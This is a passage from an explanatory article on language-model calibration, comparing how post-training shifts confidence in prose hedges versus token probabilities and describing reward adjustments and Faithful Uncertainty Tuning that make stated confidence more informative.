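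To see how both can happen, suppose a question has two options, and training changes a probability p to

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

A probability of 60% becomes 69%, and one of 80% becomes 94%. This change alone makes a well-calibrated model overconfident but doesn't affect AUROC, because the order of the probabilities stays the same. Other effects of training, such as better understanding of the task, could raise AUROC at the same time.

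Now suppose that a base model's prose also conveys 80% confidence. The table shows two things that post-training might do to it.

| | Confidence in prose | Letter probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80% | 80% | 0 points |
| Training adds hedges | 66% | 80% | 14 points |
| Training raises the letter probability | 80% | 94% | 14 points |

A researcher who tests only the finished model will find the same gap in both cases and could easily attribute both to trained hedging. In the last row, though, post-training caused the gap without changing the model's hedged wording, which is still the better guide to its accuracy.

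Leng and colleagues' experiments show that stated numbers can open the gap in the same way. They started with models that could already follow instructions and measured only what preference training added. Terranova and colleagues instead compared base models with finished assistants, and found that tuning generally improved the calibration of stated numbers and prose hedges. They attribute the improvement to better instruction-following and structured output. Instruction tuning could make stated confidence usable and preference training could then push it too high, which would explain why the two studies' results seem to conflict.

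To find out which format changed, researchers need to measure the confidence expressed in the prose and in the other format at each training stage, using the same answers where possible. If the prose becomes more cautious while accuracy and the other confidence measures stay the same, the case for trained hedging is stronger. If only the numerical confidence or token probabilities rise, the disagreement may instead reflect trained overconfidence.

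### Hedges trained to be accurate

Even proof that post-training added a hedge would not be a reason to ignore it, because training can also teach a model when to hedge. Leng and colleagues did something similar for stated numbers by changing how preference training rewarded them. Their method first removes the confidence score from a response and lets the reward model judge the rest. It then adjusts the reward:

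adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5),

where r is the reward without the score, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 1. A good response with a reward of 1.5 gets 1.9 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 20%. A poor response with a reward of 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% and 0.8 at 20%. High confidence therefore pays only when the response is better than average.

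A second method trains the reward model to prefer high confidence in good responses and low confidence in bad ones. Compared with ordinary preference training, both methods improved calibration and better separated right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose. On a set of school mathematics problems, the second method lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. The same kind of training that had made the models overconfident could therefore make their confidence more informative.

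Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, introduced earlier, does this for words by training the model on its own answers, with hedges chosen to match how often repeated samples agree. If seven samples out of ten name Canberra, the model might learn to write "It's probably Canberra", while ten out of ten would call for a much firmer phrase. The method needs no list of correct answers and is designed to leave the answers unchanged. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* reports that the method greatly reduced the mismatch between hedges and sampling agreement while preserving accuracy.

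Comparing such a language model before and after post-training would reveal many hedges that post-training produced. In the surplus-and-slope model, however, post-training has mainly raised the slope, so the hedges now follow the language model's uncertainty more closely.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning can't make hedges more reliable than the sampling agreement they are based on. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" in all ten samples, the method will teach it to give that answer without a hedge. The confident wording would match the sampling agreement, so the two formats would agree even though both were wrong.
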